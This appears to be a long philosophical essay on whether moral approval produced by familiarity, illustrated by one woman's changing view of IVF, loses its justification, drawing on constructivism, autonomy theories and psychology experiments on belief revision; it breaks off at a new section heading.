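In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) argues from evolution that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs lose their justification. The debunker he defends would give up realism rather than accept that result, and Ruth could do the same. But it would be implausible for her to adopt the crude view that whatever she approves of at the time is permissible for her. On that view, IVF would have been wrong for her in 1975 and permissible in 1995 even if nothing about the procedure or its results had changed, and she could never discover that she had been mistaken. A more plausible attitude-dependent view has to allow that people sometimes get their own values wrong.

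### Street's constructivism

On Sharon Street's constructivism, people can be wrong about their own reasons even though normative truth depends on what they value. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) defends the "practical standpoint characterization" of the view. As Schwartz and Velasco (2019) summarize it, a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, which is the outlook of someone who already values some things. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) gives the example of a talented woman with an odd pursuit that looks to others like a waste of her gifts. Given that pursuit, it would be good for her to buy a calculator. If she denied having any reason to buy one, she would be wrong by her own standards, whatever anyone else thought of the pursuit.

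Ruth can be wrong about IVF in the same way. Perhaps she believes that nobody may destroy a human life except to save another, and that an embryo is a human life. Clinics in 1995 discarded embryos, so her approval would conflict with her other convictions, however comfortable she has become. Or perhaps she has always cared most about relieving unhappiness and never thought that embryos matter. Then her disapproval in 1975 was the mistake, and familiarity brought her to the right answer by luck. A second post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that for Street a judgment is correct if it withstands scrutiny, not merely if the person holds it. The constructivist also accepts that some questions have no determinate answer, because a person's judgments can conflict. If Ruth cares about embryos and about childless couples but has never ranked the two, there may be no truth for her about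 IVF.

Other constructivists give individual outlooks less authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a Kantian version in which moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and bind every rational being. A Kantian could say Ruth is wrong about IVF even if her approval fits everything else she values.

On Street's view, Ruth's approval is safe in that case, which is a problem if familiarity has also changed her other values. In 1975 she may have felt that conception belongs inside the body. If that feeling faded along with her shock at IVF, nothing in her 1995 outlook counts against the procedure, so her approval withstands scrutiny.

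### The endorsement test

The origin of a verdict can still matter on a view like Street's, because people also have attitudes about how they form opinions. Ruth may think that television dramas shouldn't decide what she considers right. That attitude is as much a part of her practical standpoint as her concern for children, so if the dramas produced her approval, the approval conflicts with something else she values. The endorsement test is whether she would keep the attitude after learning how she acquired it, if she reflected and had correct information. This may differ from what people do when an experimenter tells them where a belief came from.

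Only some origins should count against an attitude. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses people whose consent seems defective even though it rests on genuine, unobjectionable preferences, such as a wish to live almost entirely for productivity. The fault must then lie in how the preferences were formed. Outside influence alone can't be the fault, since it helps form everyone's preferences. Four proposals about which histories are bad lead to different conclusions about Ruth.

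### Adapting to what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) introduces adaptive preferences with Aesop's fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) explains that a preference is adaptive if a person has it because she believes that certain options are unavailable, and not because of the qualities of the options she does have. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone knows that an option is closed and deliberately cultivates wants that she can satisfy. An infertile couple in 1970 would have had an adaptive preference if they came to think, without noticing why, that children ruin a marriage. If they had instead grieved and then set out to build a life around other things, that would have been character planning.

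Elster's idea fits Ruth's approval badly, because IVF became available to her during those twenty years. It might fit her earlier rejection better. If she had been infertile in 1975, with no doctor able to help her, calling IVF wrong would have resembled calling the grapes sour.

A critic could reply that by 1995 the unavailable option was a world without IVF. Raskoff, writing on the blog Practical Ethics, describes someone who drifts into being a lawyer and then comes to prefer it because it is already her life. Ruth may likewise have stopped objecting to IVF clinics because they were obviously going to stay. But people often go on condemning things they can't prevent, and Ruth could easily have done the same. The critic would need evidence that she gave up her objection because she thought it was hopeless.

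### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn thinks Elster never explains what is bad about adaptive preferences. Elster says that they aren't autonomous, but he treats autonomy as whatever remains after setting aside preferences with irrational origins, which is circular. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. People fail to decide for themselves when their commitments are "covertly influenced", meaning that the explanation of a commitment has to be hidden from them, because it would no longer be the explanation if they knew about it. For example, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he knows that he thinks so only because he can't reach them.

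Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, so that the audience wants ice cream at the interval. Someone who finds out may still want it, but she will either have other reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the frames alone do not explain a preference that she sincerely holds.

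A cause can be unconscious without being covert. People rarely make themselves hungry on purpose, but learning what causes hunger doesn't stop them being hungry or make them disown the feeling. Similarly, someone who has acquired a taste for coffee can cheerfully say that she likes it only because she kept drinking it.

Ruth can't talk about IVF this way if bare exposure fully explains her approval. Most people could not sincerely say, "There is nothing wrong with IVF, and my only ground for thinking so is that I have heard of it so often." She would have to find another reason or give up the verdict, so by Colburn's definition familiarity influenced her covertly. If she approves because the children turned out healthy, she can know this and go on approving. Colburn's test therefore separates bare exposure from experience with feedback, much as the Bayesian calculation did, but without assuming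 a moral truth independent of her attitudes. However, if Ruth really believes that whatever she feels comfortable with is permissible, she could know that her approval comes from familiarity and still approve.

Donald Bruckner replies in *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with preferences that form covertly. If the ice cream is good, it is fair to ask what the audience has lost. Colburn answers in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015) that satisfying a preference contributes to a person's well-being only if the preference has no covert explanation. That seems doubtful for ice cream. Ruth's approval raises a different issue, because it may influence how she votes or what she tells a friend who is considering treatment. If she can hold that approval only while ignorant of its cause, her friend has good reason not to rely on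 it.

### Processes a person would resist

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended. He also requires that her lack of resistance not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

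In Ruth's case, the answer may change during the process. If a friend had told her in 1975 that she would gradually stop minding IVF without ever meeting an argument for it, she might have been appalled and decided to avoid the subject. By 1990 the same prediction would hardly have troubled her, because each encounter had weakened both her aversion and her wish to keep it. Christman's condition therefore gives no single result for a change that takes twenty years unless someone decides whether to consult Ruth early in the process, which favours her first reaction, or late, which favours her approval.

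### Acceptance that power produces

Bernard Williams was concerned with political authority, and Aytac (2022) quotes two statements of his view in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. The later one, the Critical Theory Principle, holds that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. For example, a government that uses compulsory schooling to teach children that it deserves to rule can't cite their agreement as adults as proof that it does. The earlier statement covers any moral claim. It holds that if a person learns she accepts a claim solely because somebody's power led her to, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

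Nobody coerced Ruth into approving of IVF, so the later principle doesn't apply to her. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test as a counterfactual question: whether people would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they weren't subject to force. Ruth would presumably have approved of IVF without any force. The principle would matter if a government had required schools to teach that its embryo policy was right and then cited public approval as a reason to keep it.

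Aytac objects that the principle disqualifies too much. Some people accept a state's justification because the state's power over others supports their own group identity. That power has produced their acceptance without coercing them, so in his view nobody is dominating them. He proposes revising the principle to disqualify only acceptance produced by domination. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of when states are legitimate, but it is weaker when the question is how much evidence the acceptance provides. If a law reserved IVF for married couples, and married people came to approve of it because it raised their standing, their approval would be poor evidence that the law was fair to anyone else.

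### Four hard cases

The table applies each proposal to four attitudes that come from repetition or influence. For Williams it uses the Critical Theory Principle.

| Attitude | Elster | Colburn | Christman | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A taste for coffee, from drinking it | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Honesty, from childhood training | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear if the child resisted | Acceptable |
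| A wife's contentment with obeying | Suspect if lack of options explains it | Suspect if that cause must stay hidden | May be acceptable | Suspect |
| Approval of a clinic, from its own publicity | Acceptable | Suspect if the publicity works only unnoticed | Suspect if she would have resisted | Not covered |

People can come to like coffee by drinking it repeatedly, which shows that repetition alone doesn't make an attitude defective. But we can't defend Ruth's approval this way, because liking coffee doesn't involve a claim about how anyone should treat a child or an embryo.

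Honesty is a harder case for Christman's condition. Parents often teach it by punishing lies, and most children resist punishment, so the condition, read literally, could count against an adult's honesty because she resisted being punished as a child. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on its history, which fits honesty better. Williams's principle doesn't count against her honesty, because her parents used their power to teach it but honesty doesn't justify that power. If they also punished her until she agreed that they had a right to punish her, however, her agreement is no evidence that they had that right.

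Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of the contented wife, a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She dislikes washing the dishes, but she also strongly desires not to have such disobedient desires. On some theories of autonomy, people should judge their immediate desires by their desires about what to desire, which would favour suppressing her dislike of the dishes. Friedman thinks the dislike may be the more autonomous desire. Williams's principle gives the clearest result. The wife's acceptance of her husband's power does not help to justify it if that power, or the power of husbands generally, produced her acceptance. Her silence proves little either, since, as Williams says in a passage that *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013) quotes, people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

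The clinic's publicity is closest to Ruth's case. Perhaps a chain of fertility clinics paid for sympathetic storylines in the dramas she watched. Elster's account doesn't explain what is wrong with this, because the storylines closed off no options. Williams's earlier and broader statement might apply if commercial influence counts as power. Colburn and Christman can object if the storylines worked only because viewers didn't know who had paid for them, or if viewers would have resisted had they known. But an open campaign that showed real families and persuaded viewers who knew who was paying could pass both tests. It might still mislead them by leaving out the couples for whom treatment failed. An endorsement test isn't designed to detect missing evidence, so even someone who rejects objectivism needs to ask separately whether Ruth had her facts right.

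### When the process produces the endorsement

The wife might approve of her upbringing because of how she was brought up. Ruth could have the same problem. By 1995 she had seen several technologies alarm people and then become ordinary, which may have taught her not to mind getting used to things. If she says she doesn't mind that familiarity changed her view of IVF, familiarity may have produced that answer too.

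Koon's independence requirement rules out relying on that answer, just as it rules out Alex's appeal to the geese he saw. Ruth could instead judge her history using only attitudes she didn't get from living with new technology. For example, her dislike of letting other people think for her may date from her school days.

This works for a narrow influence but not for everything that shaped her, for the reason Vavova gave about debunking arguments that target all of a person's moral beliefs. An objectivist can accept that this leads to scepticism. Someone who thinks attitudes determine what is valuable can't appeal to a judge without a history, because on that view such a judge would have nothing to get right.

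Colburn's test doesn't avoid the problem. Whether a cause has to stay hidden depends on how the person would react to learning of it. If the wife were told that she values obedience only because nobody ever offered her anything else, she might answer that this is how a wife ought to learn it. She could then know the cause and still value obedience, so the cause wouldn't be covert. Thorough indoctrination might therefore pass Colburn's test, even though a half-successful attempt would fail it.

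A related charge is that constructivism is circular, because it explains the truth of some normative judgments by means of others. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Street replies that withstanding scrutiny is part of what it is to make a normative judgment, so the theory needs no further moral assumptions. This reply defends her definition, but it gives no grounds for criticizing the wife, whose judgments may all be consistent with one another.

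Williams's principle depends on what produced a person's acceptance, so it is less of a problem if she is happy with how she came to accept something. Under the principle, the wife's approval can't justify her husband's authority even if she also approves of her upbringing. But if she rejects the principle, someone who holds that all value depends on a person's own attitudes has to explain why the principle should apply to her.

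### The pragmatist account

Pragmatists in the tradition of John Dewey look less at one person's history and more at how a community deals with a problem. They treat moral norms as tools, which people revise when the norms no longer fit the situations they face. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, use this idea to explain why some technologies disrupt morality. They define "moral uncertainty" as not knowing which values apply to a situation, or how they apply. "Moral inquiry" is the attempt to resolve that uncertainty by looking for new values and concepts. It is usually collective, and it differs from controversy because the participants are still open to a shared answer.

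One of their cases is brain death. From the early 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart going when recordings showed no brain activity. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher wrote of such patients that "we had no language to describe them". Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance in 1957, but he left the definition of death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his remarks. Surgeons who wanted organs for transplants faced the same question. A symposium in 1966 couldn't agree on whether to redefine death, and some participants warned against doing it only to make transplants easier. A committee at Harvard Medical School debated whether to propose criteria for irreversible coma, criteria for brain death or a new definition of death. It published its criteria in 1968, and many people more or less accepted them.

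The concept of brain death let doctors keep the rule that a donor must be dead and still remove organs from patients whose hearts were beating. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, argue that a technology often affects morality through the concepts people use to describe what it makes possible. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, cite gene editing and autonomous weapons as technologies that create situations our existing concepts can't fully explain.

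Nickel and colleagues contrast such inquiry with an imagined world in which the contraceptive pill arrives and, within a year, people go from urging chastity to celebrating reproductive autonomy. Their only obstacle is old habit, and they have no more difficulty than someone adjusting to the city after leaving the country. They sound like Ruth, who can't remember ever being puzzled about IVF.

Nickel and colleagues explain moral disruption without claiming that inquiry justifies whatever it leads to, so a pragmatist who wants to assess Ruth's approval has to add that claim. The pragmatist would then ask whether people responded to the uncertainty about IVF with inquiry or simply stopped noticing it. Ruth did not inquire, but inquiry is collective, and others did. Besides the Warnock committee's work in Britain, Hopster and colleagues point to the concept of reproductive autonomy, which became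 more important in the 1990s as assisted reproduction established itself, and which its advocates defended as a moral right.

### Whether pragmatism approves whatever happens

If a norm is a tool for removing uncertainty, any norm that people settle into seems to have succeeded. Nickel and colleagues write that inquiry is bound by what actually helps to overcome the stress of moral uncertainty. But habituation and successful publicity also relieve that stress. Nickel and colleagues also note that the signs of uncertainty eventually disappear in all three of their historical cases. People may have answered their questions, or political camps may have crowded out the inquiry, but in either case a later observer finds that people are no longer asking.

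Their account does leave room for criticism. They suggest that social media may bypass inquiry by dividing people into groups that talk among themselves but not with each other, so a norm that spreads this way lacks the inquiry a pragmatist looks for. They also deny that every struggle over a technology involves inquiry. Software for cheating emissions tests caused a fight but no moral uncertainty, because people were indignant.

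A pragmatist will find it harder to say that a real inquiry reached a bad answer. Critics of the Harvard committee complain that the need for organs influenced it too much and that its treatment of death was philosophically shallow. People's acceptance of its criteria doesn't answer either complaint. A pragmatist could ask instead whether the inquiry might have ended differently and whether bad results would have reopened it. The disagreement about brain death in 1966 suggests that people could still have refused to accept it. If IVF had produced a series of sick children, people would almost certainly have started arguing about it again.

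This makes pragmatism more than a record of what people came to accept, but it relies on complaints, which embryos can't make. A pragmatist therefore has to decide whether embryos' interests count before judging whether the inquiry into IVF went well.

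## Retraction: what people do when told where a belief came from

Suppose the interviewer in 1995 had told Ruth that she approved of IVF only because she had got used to it, and had then asked her again whether anything was wrong with it. The endorsement test concerns her considered answer, but it is a question for psychologists whether she would actually retract her approval.

Searches of the published research have found no experiment in which people were told that their moral approval of a practice came from familiarity and then had that approval measured again. Such an experiment may exist, but the evidence found so far is indirect. It comes from experiments on factual and religious beliefs, on moods and on influences other than familiarity, so applying any of it to Ruth requires a further inference.

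Researchers have also measured different things. Some ask whether a person should become less confident on learning where a belief came from, and some ask participants to predict whether they would. Others record a judgment, give people some information and record the judgment again, which is the only one of these methods that measures retraction. The answers can differ because someone may sincerely say that people ought to distrust a belief that came from a pill, expect to do so herself, and then stay just as confident when it happens to her.

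### Michael's brain scan

The closest thing to a test of debunking arguments on ordinary people is Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo (2020), *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*. In the first of its five experiments, 173 American adults read about Michael, who states a scientific, religious or moral belief while in a brain scanner. The two moral beliefs were that killing an innocent person is wrong and that killing animals for food is wrong. Michael learns that a region of his brain was active when he stated his belief, and then reads about that region in a textbook. In one version, he reads that its activity usually accompanies true beliefs, and in another that it usually accompanies false ones. In a neutral version, he reads merely that it accompanies beliefs on that subject.

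Participants rated how this should change Michael's confidence, on a scale from −3 (much more confident that the claim is false) to 3 (much more confident that it is true). The average was 1.36 when the brain activity went with true beliefs and −0.40 when it went with false ones. So people adjust their advice to the reliability of a belief's source, which is what the epistemic premise is about. But the average was also positive, at 0.83, in the neutral version, where Michael learned nothing about whether the activity went with true or false beliefs.

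Moral beliefs were an exception. Participants did not think Michael should lose confidence in them even when the textbook linked the brain activity to false beliefs. If people generally think this way, Ruth could accept everything her critic says about familiarity and still see no reason to doubt her view of IVF. However, only 58 people read the version about false beliefs, and only about 19 of them were judging a moral belief, so a modest drop in confidence could easily have gone undetected. Some of them were judging the belief that killing innocent people is wrong, which has much more support from elsewhere than Ruth's approval of IVF, so a brain scan should hardly reduce confidence in it.

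### Working as it should

Plunkett and colleagues suspected that participants had taken the neutral version as good news because it implied that Michael's brain was working normally. In the second experiment, 107 new participants read that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Michael then learned that the region in his brain was working either normally or abnormally. Despite what they had read, participants treated normal working as a sign of truth. On average, they advised him to be more confident if the region was working normally (0.75) and to leave his confidence almost unchanged if it was working abnormally (−0.06).

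The third experiment, with 258 participants, added explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and child development. For example, some participants read that people are more likely to hold a belief if they had a normal attachment to their parents, and others read that an attachment disorder makes the belief more likely. Normal explanations raised the advised confidence by 0.34. Abnormal ones changed it by −0.17, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Participants also predicted that they would become more confident after hearing a normal explanation of their own belief than after an abnormal one. When the explanation was of the opposite belief, they expected an abnormal one to make them surer of their own view than a normal one would.

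The fourth experiment separated two meanings of "normal", which can mean common or working properly. Its 196 participants read about a pattern of brain activity that is more frequent in people who believe in God. The pattern was described as either common or rare, and as the result of either a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" or a defect. Proper functioning raised the confidence participants advised by 0.39 and a defect lowered it by 0.45, but whether the pattern was common or rare made no detectable difference.

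Participants trusted the brain system because it was doing its job, without knowing what the job was. Koon's metronome example shows that he would not share this trust in proper functioning. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, the trust would make sense if natural selection favoured true beliefs or reliable ways of forming them, but philosophers and biologists dispute that.

In the first four experiments, the researchers also asked how Michael's confidence would change, and the answers closely resembled the advice about how it should change. People may expect others to respond rationally, or participants may only have overlooked the difference between the questions. In either case, the researchers did not observe whether participants kept or gave up beliefs of their own.

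### What the critic would have to say

None of these participants read about familiarity, so I am inferring how Ruth would respond. If an interviewer told her, "You got used to it, as people normally do," she might become more confident in her approval. Getting used to things is very ordinary, and a person who never did would seem to have something wrong with her. The critic would mean that an off-track process produced Ruth's approval, but she would take the pointer to habituation as a sign that her mind was working normally.

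The fourth experiment limits this inference. The phrase "as people normally do" should reassure Ruth if she took it to mean that her mind had worked as it should. If she took it to mean only that most people get used to new technologies, the results give no reason to expect that it would. The sentence can be read either way, so the critic can't predict its effect from these results.

A critic who wanted to shake her approval would do better to describe a fault in how it formed. He could point out that repetition also softens people's judgments of real wrongdoing. But he may have less effect than someone who wants to reassure her, because across the experiments, normal explanations raised the advised confidence more strongly and consistently than abnormal ones lowered it.

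Ruth might be more affected by learning that somebody intended to influence her. Plunkett and colleagues mention earlier research in which mock jurors readily discounted information once they suspected its source had an ulterior motive. Ruth might retract her approval if told that fertility clinics had paid for the storylines she watched, but keep it if told only that she had watched a lot of television, even if the dramas had influenced her equally in both cases.

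### Disputing the causal premise

Ruth could also reply that familiarity isn't why she approves. The fifth experiment suggests that people look harder for reasons to reject an explanation when it threatens them. Its 539 participants read that scientists had traced either belief in God or atheism to normal or abnormal brain activity. They then rated seven statements about the discovery, such as whether they would accept it as probably true and whether another team should replicate it first.

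Atheists were more sceptical of the discovery when it traced atheism to an abnormality rather than normal activity, and when it traced belief in God to normal activity rather than an abnormality. Theists showed no reliable difference, although their averages leaned in the predicted direction. Participants in this experiment did not have to say how an explanation should affect a belief, so they were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers attribute the pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion.

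A rival explanation of Ruth's change of mind is that people came to accept IVF because there is nothing wrong with it. Lewry, Tsai and Lombrozo (2024), in *Are ethical explanations explanatory?*, asked participants why certain social changes had happened or might happen. One possible answer was that women in the United States got the vote because it is wrong to deny it to them. In two studies with 220 and 293 participants, many accepted such answers as real explanations. Those who believed in moral progress, or in moral principles that hold independently of what anyone thinks, were more likely to accept them.

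Lewry and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which about two thirds of American adults believed that moral progress occurs. Someone with this belief can accept that she got used to IVF and still deny that this discredits her approval, because she thinks familiarity wore away an old prejudice. The critic will answer that she is assuming what she needs to show, much as Alex did when he appealed to the geese he saw. But this section is about what people do, and many would readily defend their approval the way she does.

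### Knowing about a bias and keeping it

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes notice a bias in themselves and approve of it. This conflicts with psychologists' long-held assumption that people want to be impartial, and so would correct a bias if they noticed it.

In their first two studies, 122 and 225 participants considered statements such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They rated how well their evidence supported each statement and whether believing it would have moral benefits, such as making them more useful to society. Participants mostly believed what they thought their evidence supported. But when a statement was among the 20% they valued most on moral grounds, they believed it in 43% of the cases where they judged that the evidence did not favour it. They tended to feel justified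 in these beliefs, with an average rating of 4.92 out of 7.

The next study tested whether people can tell when a moral concern is influencing them. Its 1,070 participants each read about one of two similar 1990s studies of restaurant tipping. One had found that white customers left larger tips than customers from ethnic minorities, and the other had found no difference. Half the participants read only the aims and methods, and half also read the results. For the study that had found a difference, reading the results lowered the average quality rating from 3.84 to 3.49 out of 7. It did not change the other study's rating.

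Participants then rated how much their assessment had been affected by the thought that it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by their race. Those who had read about the racial difference reported the most influence, averaging 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 for those who read about the same study without its results. So people had some awareness of what was affecting them. Across all the groups, 74% said the concern had influenced them by the right amount.

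These were factual beliefs that people valued for moral reasons, and Cusimano and Lombrozo say they were not studying moral beliefs such as "murder is wrong". But Ruth's approval could survive her learning where it came from in a similar way. If she thinks calling IVF wrong would insult her colleague's twins, she may decide to keep her approval whatever produced it. She would then have a new motive for the belief, though an objectivist will say the motive isn't evidence for it.

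The same studies suggest that Ruth would be less willing to defend an approval that was merely convenient. Participants who thought a belief would make their lives easier or make others like them were no more likely to hold it, once the researchers allowed for its moral value and the evidence. Familiarity on its own looks more like convenience than like a moral reason. So whether Ruth retracts her approval may depend on whether she can connect it to something she is proud of.

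### When knowing the source weakens its influence

In other research, people corrected a judgment once they knew what had influenced it. In a study published in 1983 by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, apparently because they took their low mood as a sign of how their lives were going. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather. They still felt low, but they no longer judged their lives by that feeling.

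Similarly, a debunker wants Ruth to notice that her ease about IVF comes from repetition and to stop treating it as information about IVF. She probably won't do this unless someone prompts her. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them, so they usually rely on those feelings when making judgments.

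But Schwarz and Clore found that the interviewer's mention of the weather affected reported satisfaction only among people in a bad mood. They suggested that people look for explanations of unpleasant feelings more than of pleasant ones. If that applies here, Ruth would have been more willing in 1975 to attribute her unease to the strangeness of IVF than she was in 1995 to attribute her ease to familiarity. Telling people where their reactions came from would then tend to weaken initial aversion more than approval that came from getting used to the technology, even if both were equally unfounded.

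The weather study is also weak evidence, because later research has cast doubt on the effect that the interviewers corrected. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from over a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. If the weather hardly affects such answers, the original study may have exaggerated both the effect and its disappearance.

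Research on the mere exposure effect is closer to Ruth's case because the hidden influence is repetition itself. In *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) started from an earlier meta-analysis, in which repeated exposure increased liking considerably more when people had not consciously perceived the images. They proposed that people process an image more easily when they have seen it before, and take that ease as a sign that they like it unless they know where it comes from. In their account, people who know they have seen the image attribute the ease to having seen it before, and so like it less than they otherwise would.

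If this account is right, telling Ruth how often she has heard of IVF should reduce any liking that came from hearing of it. But the evidence for it is mixed. Chenier (2010), in *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*, compared people's liking for old and new items according to whether they believed they had seen them before, and called the chapter on this account "a failure to find evidence". Other theories also predict different responses to disclosure:

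- Robert Zajonc held that exposure creates a good feeling directly, because each encounter passes without bad consequences. Learning about the exposure need not remove a feeling that doesn't depend on any inference.
- Daniel Berlyne and David Stang held that people like what they recognize because recognition reduces uncertainty. Reminding someone that she has met a thing many times might then make her like it more.

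Ruth also differs from people who never noticed an image, because she knows she has often heard of IVF. It has not occurred to her that hearing of it changed her verdict, so a reminder that she has met the term before would add nothing. An experimenter may be able to supply the missing thought. People who repeatedly see a photograph of someone can come to describe that person in more stereotyped terms, and the effect weakens if the experimenter points out that they may have seen the photograph several times.

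Repeated statements tend to seem truer, and researchers have also tested remedies for this. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects, they estimated that repetition raises a statement's perceived truth by 0.37 of a standard deviation. The effect persists even when people know the relevant facts or earn money for accuracy.

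Ye and colleagues list warning people about the effect, a form of disclosure, as one remedy. Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg found in 2017 that such warnings reduce the effect. But Ye and colleagues put more weight on the first time people meet a statement, and recommend that people judge its truth then or see clear signals about its accuracy. This advice would come too late for Ruth, who had been hearing about IVF for twenty years before anyone asked what had changed her mind.

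When Effron told participants to judge by reason, the moral repetition effect disappeared, but he did not tell them that repetition had softened their judgments. His result therefore does not show whether people would stop relying on a feeling if they learned that it had faded.

### Knowledge that makes no difference

In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers were no less susceptible than academics in other fields to irrelevant influences on moral judgment. Philosophers should be good at correcting for such influences, and many know the research on them. Yet the order of trolley problem cases changed their judgments, and their choice between public health programmes depended on whether the same programmes were described in terms of lives saved or lives lost.

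Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem or the research on framing, who reported expertise on those issues, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

So knowing in general that a bias exists doesn't guarantee that a person will correct for it. Ruth might agree that people get used to things but never apply this to herself. The experiment did not test disclosure, because nobody told a philosopher, "You gave that answer because of the case you read first." A specific message like this might work even when general knowledge doesn't. It could also make people overcorrect, since they may learn the direction of a bias without knowing its size.

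### What does change moral judgments

People sometimes revise their moral beliefs in experiments, so a failure to retract a belief after disclosure is some evidence about the effect of disclosure. In 2015 Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel published two experiments with people who strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle of doing what has the best overall result. They asked participants to consider a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority thought it inappropriate to act on that principle. Afterwards participants endorsed the principle less, and the change lasted for several hours.

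This was a real before-and-after change, but a counterexample resembles a rebutting defeater, and Ruth's critic offers her only an undermining one. She might reconsider after hearing about a child harmed by IVF but not after hearing an account of her television habits. That would not necessarily be a mistake, because the child's case bears on IVF itself.

People also revise their moral judgments when they learn what others think. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants judged two everyday moral dilemmas and stated their confidence. They then saw information about a group's judgments or completed a control task, and answered again, giving 4,318 before-and-after judgments. People who held the minority view were less likely to weaken their judgment when their own side was at least as certain as the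 majority.

This is a problem for tests of disclosure, because a statement about familiarity usually also contains information about other people. If Ruth is told "You got used to IVF, as most people do," she also learns that most people accept IVF. If she became more confident, she might be deferring to the majority rather than responding to the origin of her view.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

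A direct test would first have to produce approval whose cause the researchers know. They could choose ten real but obscure technologies and ask people how wrong each one is and how confident they are. Over the next two weeks, they would frequently text each participant about five of the ten, chosen at random, without giving any information about results. Participants would then rate all ten again. The random choice would let the researchers say truthfully that repetition shifted the ratings, which nobody can say with certainty about Ruth.

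The researchers would then assign participants at random to these groups:

| Group | What participants receive before the next rating |
|---|---|
| No message | An unrelated task of the same length |
| Control message | An explanation of how repetition makes a name quicker to read |
| Disclosure | An explanation that repeated messages make a technology seem less wrong |
| Disclosure with reassurance | The same, adding that this is how a healthy mind works |
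| Disclosure with a fault | The same, adding that it also happens with harmful practices |
| Majority opinion | The true share of people who accept the technology |
| Counterargument | A reason for thinking that the technology is wrong |

The control message matches the disclosure in length and subject but gives no reason to doubt a moral judgment, so comparing the two isolates the effect of learning where the judgment came from. The reassuring version tests the prediction drawn from the experiments on Michael. The majority group shows how much of any change comes from learning about other people. The counterargument tests whether the ratings can detect revision at all. Without that check, a lack of retraction would be hard to interpret.

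All participants would rate the technologies again right after the message and once more a month later, in a survey that doesn't mention the message. An immediate change could just be politeness towards the researchers, so a change that lasts a month is better evidence of retraction. If the change disappears, that would suggest that people forgot the message and went back to relying on how the technology felt. Some participants should skip the rating just before the message, because people who have just given an answer might defend it.

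Participants' ratings of the five technologies they received no messages about provide a further check. Someone who understands the disclosure should revise her opinion only of the five she read about. If her ratings of all ten become harsher, the disclosure has made her stricter in general, and she hasn't corrected for familiarity.

Studies need to ask participants how confident they are separately from whether they think a technology is wrong. Suppose a participant is 80% confident that a technology is permissible, and 55% confident after being told that her approval came from getting used to it. If she has little other evidence, this is the response an undermining defeater requires. If her confidence instead drops to 20%, she has treated the origin of her approval as evidence that the technology is wrong, which goes further than the debunking argument does.

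The researchers could compare the three kinds of answer by describing the whole procedure to another set of people and asking half of them what participants should do and the other half what they themselves would do. If most of those asked about themselves predict that they would become less confident, but most people who actually receive the disclosure don't, then experiments about characters like Michael are a poor guide to retraction.

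The main obstacle is that the effect is probably small. Suppose repetition shifted ratings by 0.12 of a standard deviation, as in the text-message study, and disclosure removed all of that shift. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.12², or about 1,090 people per group. A study with seven groups would need over 7,600 people. If disclosure removed only half of the shift, the study would need four times as many.

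Researchers could study larger changes in opinion by recruiting people whose views shifted over years. Some long-running surveys follow the same people, and may have recorded someone rejecting a technology and later accepting it. An interviewer could show such a person her two answers, explain what experiments have found about familiarity, and ask for her opinion again, while other participants receive the control message. Her situation would be much closer to Ruth's. But the interviewer could tell her only that familiarity may have contributed to the change, and a participant who kept her approval might be right that it had not.

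## Idealized extrapolation: should habituated verdicts be discounted?
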